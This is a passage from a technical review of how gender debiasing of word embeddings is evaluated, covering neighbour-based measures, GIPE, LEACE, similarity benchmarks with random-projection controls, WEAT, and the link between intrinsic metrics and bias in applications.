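The choice of nonlinear classifier matters too. Ravfogel and colleagues mention in a footnote that a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance after INLP. If they had repeated only the original classification test, they would have missed the information that the neural network recovered.

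Haghighatkhah and colleagues print the neighbour correlations as percentages and write that INLP reduces the gender bias of professions from 85.2% to 73.4%. The second figure is a correlation of 0.734, but the wording wrongly suggests that 73.4% of the neighbours are biased. Squaring the correlations gives a better idea of the change. A profession's original bias accounted for 73% of the variation in its neighbours' bias before INLP and 54% afterwards.

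INLP is not obviously better than Hard-Debias at reducing this kind of bias. For professions, the correlation fell by 0.118 after INLP and by 0.141 after Hard-Debias, although the two methods started from different embeddings. INLP can be compared more directly with mean projection, because both used the same GloVe vectors. INLP replaced far more neighbours of random words than mean projection did, yet the correlations for professions after the two methods differ by just 0.011. The extra changes made by INLP's 35 projections therefore did very little to reduce gender bias among the neighbours of occupations.

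### The case of "chemist"

Ravfogel and colleagues qualify their neighbour result in a footnote. If words about science originally leaned towards men, the neighbour test will still count "chemist" as male-leaning after debiasing, because it is close to other science words. That closeness reflects the meaning of "chemist" and is not a sign of bias in the word itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "footballer" and "football", which both lean strongly towards men but would be similar even if they did not.

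The objection is valid because bias by neighbours labels the neighbours by their bias in the original embedding and never updates the labels. Even if debiasing removed all gender information from "physics", the word would still count as a male-leaning neighbour of "chemist". The correlation could therefore stay well above zero in an unbiased embedding, and it is unclear what value a perfect debiasing method should reach.

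However, the objection doesn't explain all the neighbours. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, "homemaker", "housewife" and "waitress" are the second, fourth and eighth nearest neighbours of "schoolteacher", and "prostitute" is the 69th nearest neighbour of "receptionist". These words seem to have little in common beyond being stereotypically female occupations or roles. A more informative test would hold the subject constant. For example, it could check whether, among medical occupations, "nurse" is closer to other female-leaning jobs than its duties would explain.

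A similarity between words can have a legitimate reason and still cause harm. A program that learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men could use an applicant's scientific vocabulary as a substitute for gender, even if "chemist" belongs next to "physicist". Preventing this within the embedding would require making science words harder to recognise as science words. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the embedding is for.

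### Sorting neighbours by their gender component

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, tried to separate the two kinds of neighbour. They used a measure of indirect bias from Bolukbasi and colleagues, which gives the share of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction. For vectors w and v of length one,

β(w, v) = [w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w·v)

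where w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors after projection. In the earlier example, projection lowers the cosine of two strongly gendered words from 0.70 to 0.64, so β is about 0.08. For the pair with small gender components, β is below 0.001.

Kumar and colleagues call a neighbour illicit if β exceeds a threshold θ, which is usually 0.05. They combine the results for all words into the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE):

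η(w) = share of the 100 nearest neighbours of w with β > θ

γ(w) = 1 + share of the words that have w as a neighbour for which β > θ

GIPE = Σ γ(w)η(w) / Σ γ(w)

GIPE is thus a weighted average of η that gives more weight to words that are illicit neighbours of other words. The weights are needed because being a neighbour isn't always mutual. For example, "nurse" is among the 100 nearest neighbours of "sweetheart", but not the other way round.

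Their debiasing method, RAN-Debias, searches for a new vector w_d for each word that isn't gendered by definition. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

F = (1/8)F_r + (6/8)F_a + (1/8)F_n

- F_r, repulsion, is the average absolute cosine between w_d and the original illicit neighbours.
- F_a, attraction, is half the difference between 1 and the cosine of w_d with the word's original vector.
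- F_n, neutralisation, is the absolute cosine between w_d and the gender direction.

Hard-Debias has no equivalent of the repulsion term, which pushes "nurse" away from "housekeeper" as well as from "she". Kumar and colleagues chose the words to debias with the help of dictionary definitions instead of a classifier trained on the embedding, because such a classifier can inherit the embedding's bias. They debiased 274,724 of the 322,636 words in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and left the rest alone. These are the GIPE scores for three thresholds:

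| Embedding | θ = 0.03 | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Hard-Debias | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.142 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

RAN-Debias has the lowest score at every threshold, and GN-GloVe does worse than the original embedding. Without the repulsion term, RAN-Debias scores 0.015 at the middle threshold, the same as Hard-Debias. But on the smaller set of words that Hard-Debias changes, it scores lower than RAN-Debias at the highest threshold, by 0.007 to 0.011.

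The ranks of individual neighbours show more clearly what the method does. Kumar and colleagues picked neighbours that they considered biased or legitimate and recorded how near they were to a word, with 1 for the nearest:

| Word | Neighbour | Their judgement | Original | Hard-Debias | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | woman | biased | 25 | 144 | 97 |
| nurse | housekeeper | biased | 29 | 54 | 152 |
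| nurse | midwife | legitimate | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| nurse | nursing | legitimate | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| socialite | heiress | biased | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| socialite | actress | biased | 19 | 16 | 120 |
| socialite | philanthropist | legitimate | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Hard-Debias moves "nurse" further from the explicitly female word "woman" than RAN-Debias does, but leaves it much closer to "housekeeper". Gonen and Goldberg described this pattern. RAN-Debias moves "nurse" away from both words and keeps "midwife" as its second-nearest neighbour. Its results may depend on the embedding, though, because *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* found unrelated neighbours for "nurse" in word2vec.

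"Socialite" is a harder case. Its two nearest neighbours were "businesswoman" and "heiress", and both remain among its first nine after RAN-Debias. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, since the meaning of "socialite" depends heavily on such words. Inherited wealth is part of the usual idea of a socialite, but being female is not part of the definition. Ideally, "socialite" would arguably stay as close as it is to inherited wealth and be equally close to "heir" and "heiress". A method that labels the whole word "heiress" as either biased or legitimate can't produce that result. The labels also depend heavily on judgement, and a stricter critic might have put "midwife" on the other list.

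A more fundamental problem with GIPE is that β depends on the original gender direction. After projection, w⊥ equals w for every neutral word, so β would be zero for all pairs and the score would always be perfect. Kumar and colleagues therefore compute β from the original embedding. This avoids a meaningless result but still assumes that all illicit similarity lies along one direction. Gonen and Goldberg had argued against this assumption, writing that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

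The assumption strongly affects the results. A GIPE of 0.038 means that, in the weighted average, only about 4 of a word's 100 neighbours in the original GloVe embedding are illicit. Two words that are close because both appear with "delicate" or "caring" may have small components along the gender direction, and GIPE then counts their similarity as legitimate. It can also count legitimate neighbours as illicit. If "footballer" and "football" had a cosine of 0.70 and gender components of 0.4, their β of 0.08 would make them illicit neighbours.

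There is also no obvious way to choose the threshold θ. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.07 reduces the original embedding's GIPE score almost eightfold, although the vectors are unchanged. The comparison also favours RAN-Debias, because it repels neighbours with a β above 0.05 and GIPE then counts neighbours with a high β. A low GIPE shows that the repulsion worked, but it is weak evidence that the remaining neighbours are free of gender bias.

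### Stable neighbours and full removal

If gender correlates with the subject of a word, no method can remove all information about the original gender labels while keeping all information about the subject. Suppose 80% of science words originally leaned towards men and 80% of arts words towards women. Anyone who can recognise science and arts words in the debiased embedding can guess their original gender labels with 80% accuracy. To reduce this to 50%, the method has to make science and arts words harder to tell apart.

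Information theory gives the limit exactly. Let Z be a debiased vector, A the word's original gender label and Y its subject. Write I for the information that two things share and H(Y | A) for the uncertainty about the subject that remains once one knows the gender label. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A) = I(Z; Y | A) ≤ H(Y | A)

With equal numbers of science and arts words, identifying the subject takes one bit of information, and H(Y | A) is 0.72 bits. Removing all information about A therefore loses at least 0.28 bits of information about the subject. Linear guarding avoids this loss because it leaves nonlinear information in place, which is one reason INLP can keep "chemist" among the sciences.

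Experiments with stronger methods show the same conflict. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) introduced KRaM, which trains a neural network to push words of the same gender apart while keeping the overall volume of the space roughly constant. They measured preservation by the share of a word's neighbours that stay the same. They counted half the dataset as a word's neighbours, so random vectors would score 0.50.

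Saillenfest and Lemberger used the same measure for their own method, LEOPARD. Its strongest version first uses LEACE to give the male-leaning and female-leaning words the same average, and then looks for a projection that makes the whole distributions of the two groups match. It keeps 125 of the 300 dimensions. The table shows how well a neural network could still predict gender after each method, and how many neighbours stayed the same:

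| Method | Accuracy at predicting gender | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| R-LACE (linear) | 95.5% | 0.93 |
| INLP (linear) | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 |
| LEOPARD, strongest version | 51.8% | 0.76 |

The first three rows are from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reran KRaM, they got an accuracy of 53.7% and an overlap of 0.62, so the two sets of results are close enough to compare. The methods that keep the most neighbours also leave the most gender information, but the trade-off varies between methods. LEOPARD removes as much gender information as KRaM and keeps more neighbours, though its overlap is still only about halfway between that of random vectors and that of the original embedding.

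Debiasing should cause some of that loss. The dataset consists of male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words, and a neighbourhood that covers half of it reflects the broad layout of the space, which depends a lot on gender. A method that mixes the groups therefore has to change which words fall into the nearer half. The overlap score drops by the same amount whether a lost neighbour was close only because of gender or close in meaning.

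Low overlap is not evidence that gender information has been removed either. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested CLUB, a method based on estimates of shared information. CLUB reduced the overlap to 0.55, close to random, but a neural network still predicted gender with 98.1% accuracy because CLUB had rearranged the neighbours within each gender while keeping the genders separate.

Removing more directions doesn't reliably help. Kresin and colleagues removed an increasing number of principal components of the differences between gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", from GloVe, word2vec and FastText. Removing the first component, which is the usual gender direction, took away almost all the bias by projection. Removing further components made the neighbours less and less stable, while the WEAT scores rose and fell without a consistent pattern. The later components evidently contain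 little useful gender information, even though stereotyped words are still associated with each other.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues left open how much other information a method must lose to remove an attribute completely. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses this question with information theory and derives methods that reach the theoretical limits in experiments. More recent work has mostly moved from static embeddings to the internal representations of language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes gender from representations of short biographies in BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek, with a better trade-off than earlier methods.

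It measures preservation by how well a classifier can still recognise the person's profession, so a method is not penalised for breaking up neighbourhoods that depended only on gender. But professions correlate with gender, so removing all gender information still lowers the preservation score.

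## Similarity benchmarks and the comparison with random projections

Neighbour lists show what happened to individual words. To support the claim that a whole embedding has kept its meaning, researchers usually add scores that summarise many words. This makes it harder to pick a flattering example, but a good score may have nothing to do with gender, and an average can stay high even when a few words are seriously damaged.

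### Human ratings and analogies

For a similarity benchmark, people rate pairs of words, and researchers check whether an embedding's cosine similarities put the pairs in the same order. SimLex-999 has 999 pairs and covers similarity in a strict sense: "car" and "petrol" are closely related but not similar. WordSim-353 has separate scores for similarity and relatedness. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

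ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the difference between a pair's rank by human rating and its rank by cosine. The formula assumes no ties. If four pairs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by human rating and 2, 1, 3, 4 by cosine, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

*DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform for measuring and removing bias. The platform offers both benchmarks alongside its bias tests because debiasing may make an embedding less useful in general. The benchmarks have an advantage over neighbour lists because their ratings come from people with no stake in the debiasing method.

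But similarity benchmarks cover few words. SimLex-999 can contain at most 1,998 different words, or 1.3% of a vocabulary of 150,000. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked its pairs by hand and found only 62 that include a word with an explicitly gendered meaning. Like lists of random words, the benchmark contains few words that debiasing should change, so a method could scramble the vectors of every first name and hardly affect the score.

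Analogy benchmarks test differences between vectors. For a question such as "a is to b as c is to what?", the program looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with b − a + c. The score is the share of questions it gets right, and a near miss usually counts the same as an unrelated word. Questions that rely on gender, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", are a problem because a method that removes gender from every word should fail them.

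### Why INLP raised the similarity scores

INLP deletes directions from the embedding, so it can only lose information. Yet Ravfogel and colleagues found that the debiased vectors agreed better with human ratings on all four tests they tried. Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues later ran on the same tests, changed the scores very little:

| Benchmark | Original | Mean projection | INLP |
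|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

Ravfogel and colleagues called the improvement "rather surprising". They suggested that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, so that removing it brings the cosine similarities closer to human ratings. They did not test this hypothesis.

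The results for mean projection are evidence against this explanation. A single projection already reduces a linear classifier to chance, so if removing gender information caused the improvement, mean projection should produce most of it. On SimLex-999, it produced 0.012 of the 0.116 improvement.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also followed the SimLex-999 score through INLP's 35 rounds. It rose mainly between the 8th and 14th rounds, by which time a linear classifier could barely detect gender. This timing is only suggestive, because the classifier's accuracy was still falling slightly until about the 12th round.

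Their main experiment was a control. They replaced some or all of INLP's projections with projections along random directions, which have no particular connection to gender, and repeated each version 500 times:

| Procedure | SimLex-999 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.373 | |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
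| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 | |

Random projections alone produced 64% of INLP's improvement. Applying mean projection first raised this to about 90%, and INLP's score lies within the interval. A higher SimLex-999 score is therefore not evidence that the method removed gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from reducing dimensions in general, not from removing gender. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because starting with mean projection raised the average from 0.447 to 0.478, a difference of more than three times the standard deviation between runs. Removing gender therefore seems to help a little.

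"Dimensions in general" is also too broad, because the experiment favoured random directions along which the word vectors vary a lot. Directions chosen uniformly at random would probably have had much less effect. Removing 35 of 300 such directions keeps, on average, 265/300 or 88% of every dot product and squared length, so the cosines would hardly change on average.

A more likely explanation is that a few directions with high variance distort the cosines, as in the anisotropic embeddings that Ono and colleagues whitened. Suppose two similar words have a cosine of 0.55, and two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.60 because both have a component of 0.5 along a direction that has little to do with meaning. The similar words have components of only 0.1 along it. Removing the direction lowers the unrelated pair's cosine to (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and leaves the similar pair's at (0.55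 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.55. The pairs are now in the right order, although the vectors contain less information.

The improvement is still real, and a search engine that ranks words by cosine might work better with the new vectors. But most of that improvement doesn't require debiasing.

Scores can rise after other kinds of debiasing too. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, trained a neural network to bring each word's vector closer to its dictionary definition. For GloVe, the SimLex-999 correlation rose from 0.395 to 0.451. For FastText, it rose from 0.442 to 0.473, but accuracy on Google's analogy set fell from 87.1% to 85.7%.

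Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the higher similarity scores to the dictionary. This is plausible because their method, unlike a projection, can add information. Testing it would require training the same network without the definitions and checking whether the scores still rise.

### Random projections and WEAT

INLP also had lower WEAT scores than mean projection on two of the three gender tests, which might suggest that its extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used first names for the gendered words, as Gonen and Goldberg had done, and reported these scores:

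| Test | Original | Mean projection | INLP, 1 round | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.278 | 0.008 |
| Maths and arts | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.347 | 0.084 |
| Science and arts | 0.467 | 0.110 | 0.203 | −0.310 |

They call these numbers WEAT "values" to distinguish them from p-values, but give no formula. The numbers are probably the raw test statistic, not the effect size d. Other researchers found a d of 1.7 to 1.8 for career and family in GloVe embeddings, so 0.738 would be strangely low for d. As a sum over eight words per set, it corresponds to an average difference in association of 0.09, which is a normal size for cosines. The terms are easy to confuse because some papers use them differently, and Friedrich and colleagues call the raw sum an "effect size".

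The raw statistic shrinks when all associations shrink, while d does not. If 0.738 and 0.173 are raw statistics, the fall after mean projection means that the association became much weaker, but not that the male and female names overlap more than before.

When Haghighatkhah and colleagues added 34 random projections to mean projection, the average score for career and family fell to INLP's level. The score for maths and arts was slightly above INLP's, and the score for science and arts was close to zero, which is better than INLP's reversed association of −0.310. Eight rounds of INLP followed by random projections gave similar results.

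Random projections from the start slightly raised WEAT scores in most cases, whereas on SimLex-999 they produced most of the improvement on their own. To lower WEAT scores, a method first has to remove some gender information. After that, random directions work about as well as the ones INLP learns.

The scores also changed unevenly during INLP. They fell to the level of mean projection within two to four rounds, rose again, and then dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25, when the association between science and men reversed.

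The control takes away a reason to believe that INLP's later rounds remove more gender bias. Those rounds may still remove some, because two procedures can reach the same score in different ways. The control also covers only one embedding and three short word lists, and it does not explain why random projections lower the scores.

### Removing one component after another

Kresin and colleagues removed successive principal components of the gendered pair differences. Bias by projection fell sharply after they removed the first component. As they removed more, neighbour overlap declined and average displacement, the mean distance ‖v − v'‖ between each word's old and new vectors, kept growing. WEAT scores, calculated here as differences in association without dividing by a standard deviation, rose and fell differently in each of the three embeddings.

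Some of this follows from the algebra. If the gender direction is the first component, removing that component makes every word's bias by projection exactly zero. The displacement after removing components u₁ to u_k is

‖v − v'‖ = √((v·u₁)² + (v·u₂)² + ... + (v·u_k)²)

Each further component adds a squared term, which is never negative, so displacement cannot fall. The WEAT and neighbour-overlap results are the informative ones.

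Kresin and colleagues also removed each component separately. Only the first had much effect on bias by projection, and no single component had much effect on WEAT scores. They conclude that the associations measured by WEAT are spread over many dimensions. This fits what Gonen and Goldberg found, but erratic WEAT scores may also be noise from short word lists, as they seem to be with INLP.

A comparison with random directions would also help here. If removing ten random directions changes the nearest neighbours as much as removing ten gender components, we can learn little about gender from the decline in overlap. Kresin and colleagues show their results as normalised curves and do not state how many neighbours they counted, so readers can see that overlap fell but not by how much.

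Displacement is a weaker measure of damage than neighbour overlap, because rotating the whole embedding can move every vector a long way without changing any cosines or neighbours.

### Coherence and quality tests

Sunipa Dev and Jeff Phillips introduced two more tests in 2019. The Embedding Coherence Test, as Friedrich and colleagues describe it, averages the male words into one vector and the female words into another. It then ranks a list of words, such as occupations, by their similarity to each average and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A low correlation indicates bias, so the test measures the removal of bias rather than the preservation of useful information. The Embedding Quality Test measures the share of analogies that the embedding completes correctly, also accepting plurals and synonyms of the expected word.

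Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, used both names in a study of intersectional bias, or bias involving combinations such as gender and race. They built more than 1,600 compound identities by adding the vectors of gender words and race words or joining them end to end. They then reduced the identities' components along two directions, warmth and competence, which social psychologists use to describe stereotypes.

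For their coherence test, however, they rank the similarities between identities and words for warmth and competence before and after debiasing and correlate the two rankings, so an unmodified embedding scores 1.

| Embedding | Coherence, compound identities | Quality, compound identities |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.9988 | 0.027 |
| GloVe | 0.9988 | 0.111 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.9983 | 0.127 |

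Kocadag and colleagues conclude that debiasing adequately preserves both coherence and quality. A coherence of 0.999 looks impressive, but one of their three methods would score close to 1 almost regardless of what it removed. This method subtracts the same vector b from every identity w. For any given attribute word a,

(w − b)·a = w·a − b·a

The dot product falls by the same amount for every identity, so their order changes only because of small differences in vector length. The difference between two identities, (w₁ − b) − (w₂ − b) = w₁ − w₂, does not change. The score is high because the method preserves the identities' positions relative to one another.

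The quality scores are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for the compound identities before debiasing. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much debiasing damaged an embedding that completes 2.7% of analogies correctly. Earlier word2vec results reproduced in the paper range from 0.042 to 0.075 for single groups before debiasing, so the test is very hard even for an intact embedding. The same table lists coherence scores of 0.30 to 0.83 before debiasing. Those must come from the original version of the test, because under the new definition they would all be 1.

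The two tests can also give conflicting results. On word2vec, the most cautious of the three methods scored highest on coherence (0.9996) and lowest on quality (0.020).

### What human raters noticed

Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, asked people to judge the debiased embeddings more directly. Their method uses a neural network to split each word's vector into a gender part and a remainder, reverses the gender part, and averages the original and reversed versions of the word. To compare it with other methods, they used each embedding to complete 84 analogies such as "man is to woman as boss is to what?" Eighteen people judged whether each result showed gender bias and whether it made sense.

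The table compares their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two automatic scores for the same embeddings. The first is the percentage loss in performance when a program uses the embedding to label parts of speech. The second is SemBias, a test that uses the embedding to pick out a pair such as "hero" and "heroine" from four pairs by comparing each pair's difference with "he" minus "she".

| Embedding | Free of bias (people) | Makes sense (people) | Loss in labelling | SemBias |
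|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.447 | 0.875 | | 80.2% |
| Hard-Debias | 0.491 | 0.652 | 0.66% | 88.0% |
| Subtraction, using first names | 0.610 | 0.761 | 0.69% | 80.2% |
| Conceptor | 0.552 | 0.827 | 0.50% | 73.6% |
| Gender-preserving, from GN-GloVe | 0.328 | 0.421 | 3.56% | 98.4% |
| Shin and colleagues, linear version | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.29% | 100% |
| Shin and colleagues, kernel version | 0.615 | 0.744 | 0.12% | 92.0% |

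After Hard-Debias, the rating for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.652, while performance on part-of-speech tagging fell by less than 1%. Performance on dividing sentences into phrases and finding names fell by less than 0.01%. These tasks depend mostly on grammar and on what kind of thing a word refers to, so performance on them can stay almost the same despite a change that people notice at once.

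The automatic scores also rank the methods differently from the human ratings. Across the six debiased embeddings, the rank correlation between people's ratings of sense and a small loss in labelling performance is 0.37. The correlation is slightly negative without the gender-preserving method, which comes last on both measures. That method has the second-best SemBias score, but people gave it the worst ratings for both bias and sense.

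WEAT did better on its career and family test, where embeddings with effect sizes closer to zero tended to get better human ratings for bias (a rank correlation of 0.89 across all seven embeddings). But the correlation was only 0.18 for maths and arts and 0.43 for science and arts, and seven embeddings are too few to establish how well WEAT predicts human ratings.

All the questions concern gendered pairs and stereotyped words, so the fall to 0.652 does not measure general damage. Hard-Debias also leaves some of these questions without a good answer. After equalising, "woman" minus "man" lies entirely along the gender direction, where "boss" and every other neutral word have no component. The most sensible answer to "man is to woman as boss is to what?" is then "boss", but programs usually exclude the words in the question, so they return either a word close to "boss" or an explicitly female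 one. Either may look odd.

### The smallest possible change

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is designed to debias word vectors while moving them as little as possible. Among all methods that achieve linear guarding by multiplying the vectors by a matrix and adding a constant, it produces the smallest average squared displacement.

For two groups, let δ be the difference between their average vectors, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. LEACE then gives

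x' = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each word along δ so that the two group averages coincide, but the two methods differ in how far they move each word. Mean projection removes a word's whole component along δ, including variation unrelated to gender. LEACE moves a word according to how strongly the best linear predictor, δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), associates it with one group.

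In two dimensions, suppose μ is zero, δ is (1, 1), and the two axes are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The average squared displacement is δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖² = 5/2 = 2.5 for mean projection and ‖δ‖²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = 2/1.25 = 1.6 for LEACE. The groups differ by the same amount on both axes, but LEACE relies more on the second, where the difference is more informative because there is less unrelated variation.

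The guarantee holds even if some directions matter more than others. But it concerns an average over words, which can be small even when a few words are severely damaged. Suppose that debiasing moves 750 first names in a vocabulary of 150,000 by 0.4 each and all other words by 0.02. The average displacement is 0.022, compared with 0.020 if the names had also moved by 0.02. A method that moved every word by 0.03 would have a worse average, although it might leave nearly all neighbours in place.

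Similarity benchmarks can also miss damage to particular groups of words. INLP replaced most of the listed neighbours of first names while its SimLex-999 score went up. Reporting displacement and neighbour overlap separately for each group of words would reveal such damage without new ratings.

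## Whether the scores predict bias in applications

The stereotypes in an embedding do harm when a system that uses it treats people unfairly. WEAT scores and neighbour lists are intrinsic measures, which describe the embedding itself, while extrinsic measures describe the behaviour of a system that uses it. A low WEAT score matters to someone who wants a fair system only if it predicts low bias in that system.

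A common extrinsic measure is the gap in true positive rates. Suppose a program predicts people's professions from their biographies. Its true positive rate for female surgeons is the share of female surgeons whom it recognises as surgeons. For gender z and profession y,

TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

Gap(y) = TPR(female, y) − TPR(male, y)

where Y is a person's real profession, Ŷ the predicted one and Z the person's gender. If the program recognises 70% of female surgeons and 85% of male ones, the gap is −0.15. To combine professions, researchers take the root mean square, √(mean of Gap²), so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel. Gaps of −0.15 and 0.05 combine to 0.11.

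The true positive rate is also called recall. Some researchers also compare precision, the share of a program's positive predictions that are correct.

### Making embeddings less and more biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers from 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no research that had tested whether reducing bias in an embedding also reduces it in applications.

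A handful of debiased embeddings would give too few points for a correlation, so they also made embeddings more biased. They trained word2vec and FastText embeddings and varied the bias in two ways. First, they deleted sentences from the training text. Deleting some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduces bias, and deleting sentences that go against the stereotype increases it. Second, they used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of trained vectors together or apart. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

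They then trained a system on each embedding and compared the WEAT effect size with the system's gaps in precision and recall. One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, pairs sentences such as "The doctor hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed" with the same sentences using the other pronoun. The gap is the difference in performance between sentences that match a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

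Testing Spanish embeddings required new WEAT lists because, in the existing translation, nearly all the words for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender have similar vectors. The new lists used pairs of adjectives such as "científico" and "científica" instead.

| Task and bias | word2vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | no significant correlation |
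| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision in some conditions | positive for recall, but only after changing the training text |

The overall results for English hate speech hide opposite trends in recall. The correlation was moderately positive among embeddings changed with Attract-Repel and moderately negative among those trained on changed text. The direction of the bias could also depend on the embedding algorithm. Before any modification, the FastText system's precision was 10 points higher on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower.

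Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should test applications directly instead of using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They still consider WEAT a good tool for studying bias in human writing.

Their evidence that WEAT doesn't predict application bias in general is strong, but it has little bearing on the methods that researchers most often defend with WEAT. They left out projection because they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications, since it barely changes which words cluster together. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also tested only classification tasks, not text generation.

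### When both tests use the same words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had disagreed because they tested different stereotypes. The WEAT lists cover maths, science, arts, careers and family, whereas WinoBias covers occupations. An embedding could associate "algebra" equally with men and women and still associate "physician" with men.

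They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings for each setting and took the WEAT words from the test data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations as target words, and "he" and "him" against "she" and "her" as attribute words. These are the rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps:

| Extrinsic test | WEAT with words from the test | WEAT with the standard lists |
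|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The result for coreference is a reversal, but the comparison changed both the words used to measure WEAT and the words altered to make the embeddings more or less biased. When Katô and Miyao measured WEAT with the WinoBias occupations, they had altered those occupations and similar words. When they used the standard lists, they had altered words related to maths, arts and family. Moving "algebra" closer to "she" is unlikely to change how a coreference system treats "physician". The near-zero correlations therefore show mainly that changing one stereotype has little effect on another.

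*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) provides a cleaner comparison, though it tested language models and used a different intrinsic measure. It kept the same debiased models and changed only the data for the intrinsic measure. The intrinsic measure accounted for 57% of the variation in extrinsic bias when its data came from the biographies used for the extrinsic test, and 2.5% when its data came from WinoBias.

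Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the coreference test resembles WEAT because it depends directly on which occupation is matched with which pronoun. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on the whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful. They also point out that a stronger association between a group and hateful words should push the gaps in precision and recall in opposite directions, which would largely cancel out in a score that combines the two. The results did not clearly follow this pattern, so the explanation remains uncertain.

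Even if WEAT scores correlate strongly with bias in a system, they can't replace testing the system itself. In the coreference experiments, a gap of about 0.1 in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, remained when WEAT was zero, so debiasing an embedding until it passed WEAT would still have left the system biased.

### Predicting professions from biographies

INLP and mean projection have both been tested extrinsically, on 393,423 short web biographies of people in 28 professions. The classifier received each biography as word counts, a combination of its FastText word vectors, or a single vector from the language model BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to these representations, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues later repeated the experiment and added mean projection. The gaps are root mean squares over all the professions.

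| | Ravfogel: before | Ravfogel: INLP | Haghighatkhah: before | Haghighatkhah: INLP | Haghighatkhah: mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Gap, word counts | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.182 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Gap, FastText | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
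| Gap, BERT | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.153 | 0.065 | 0.087 |

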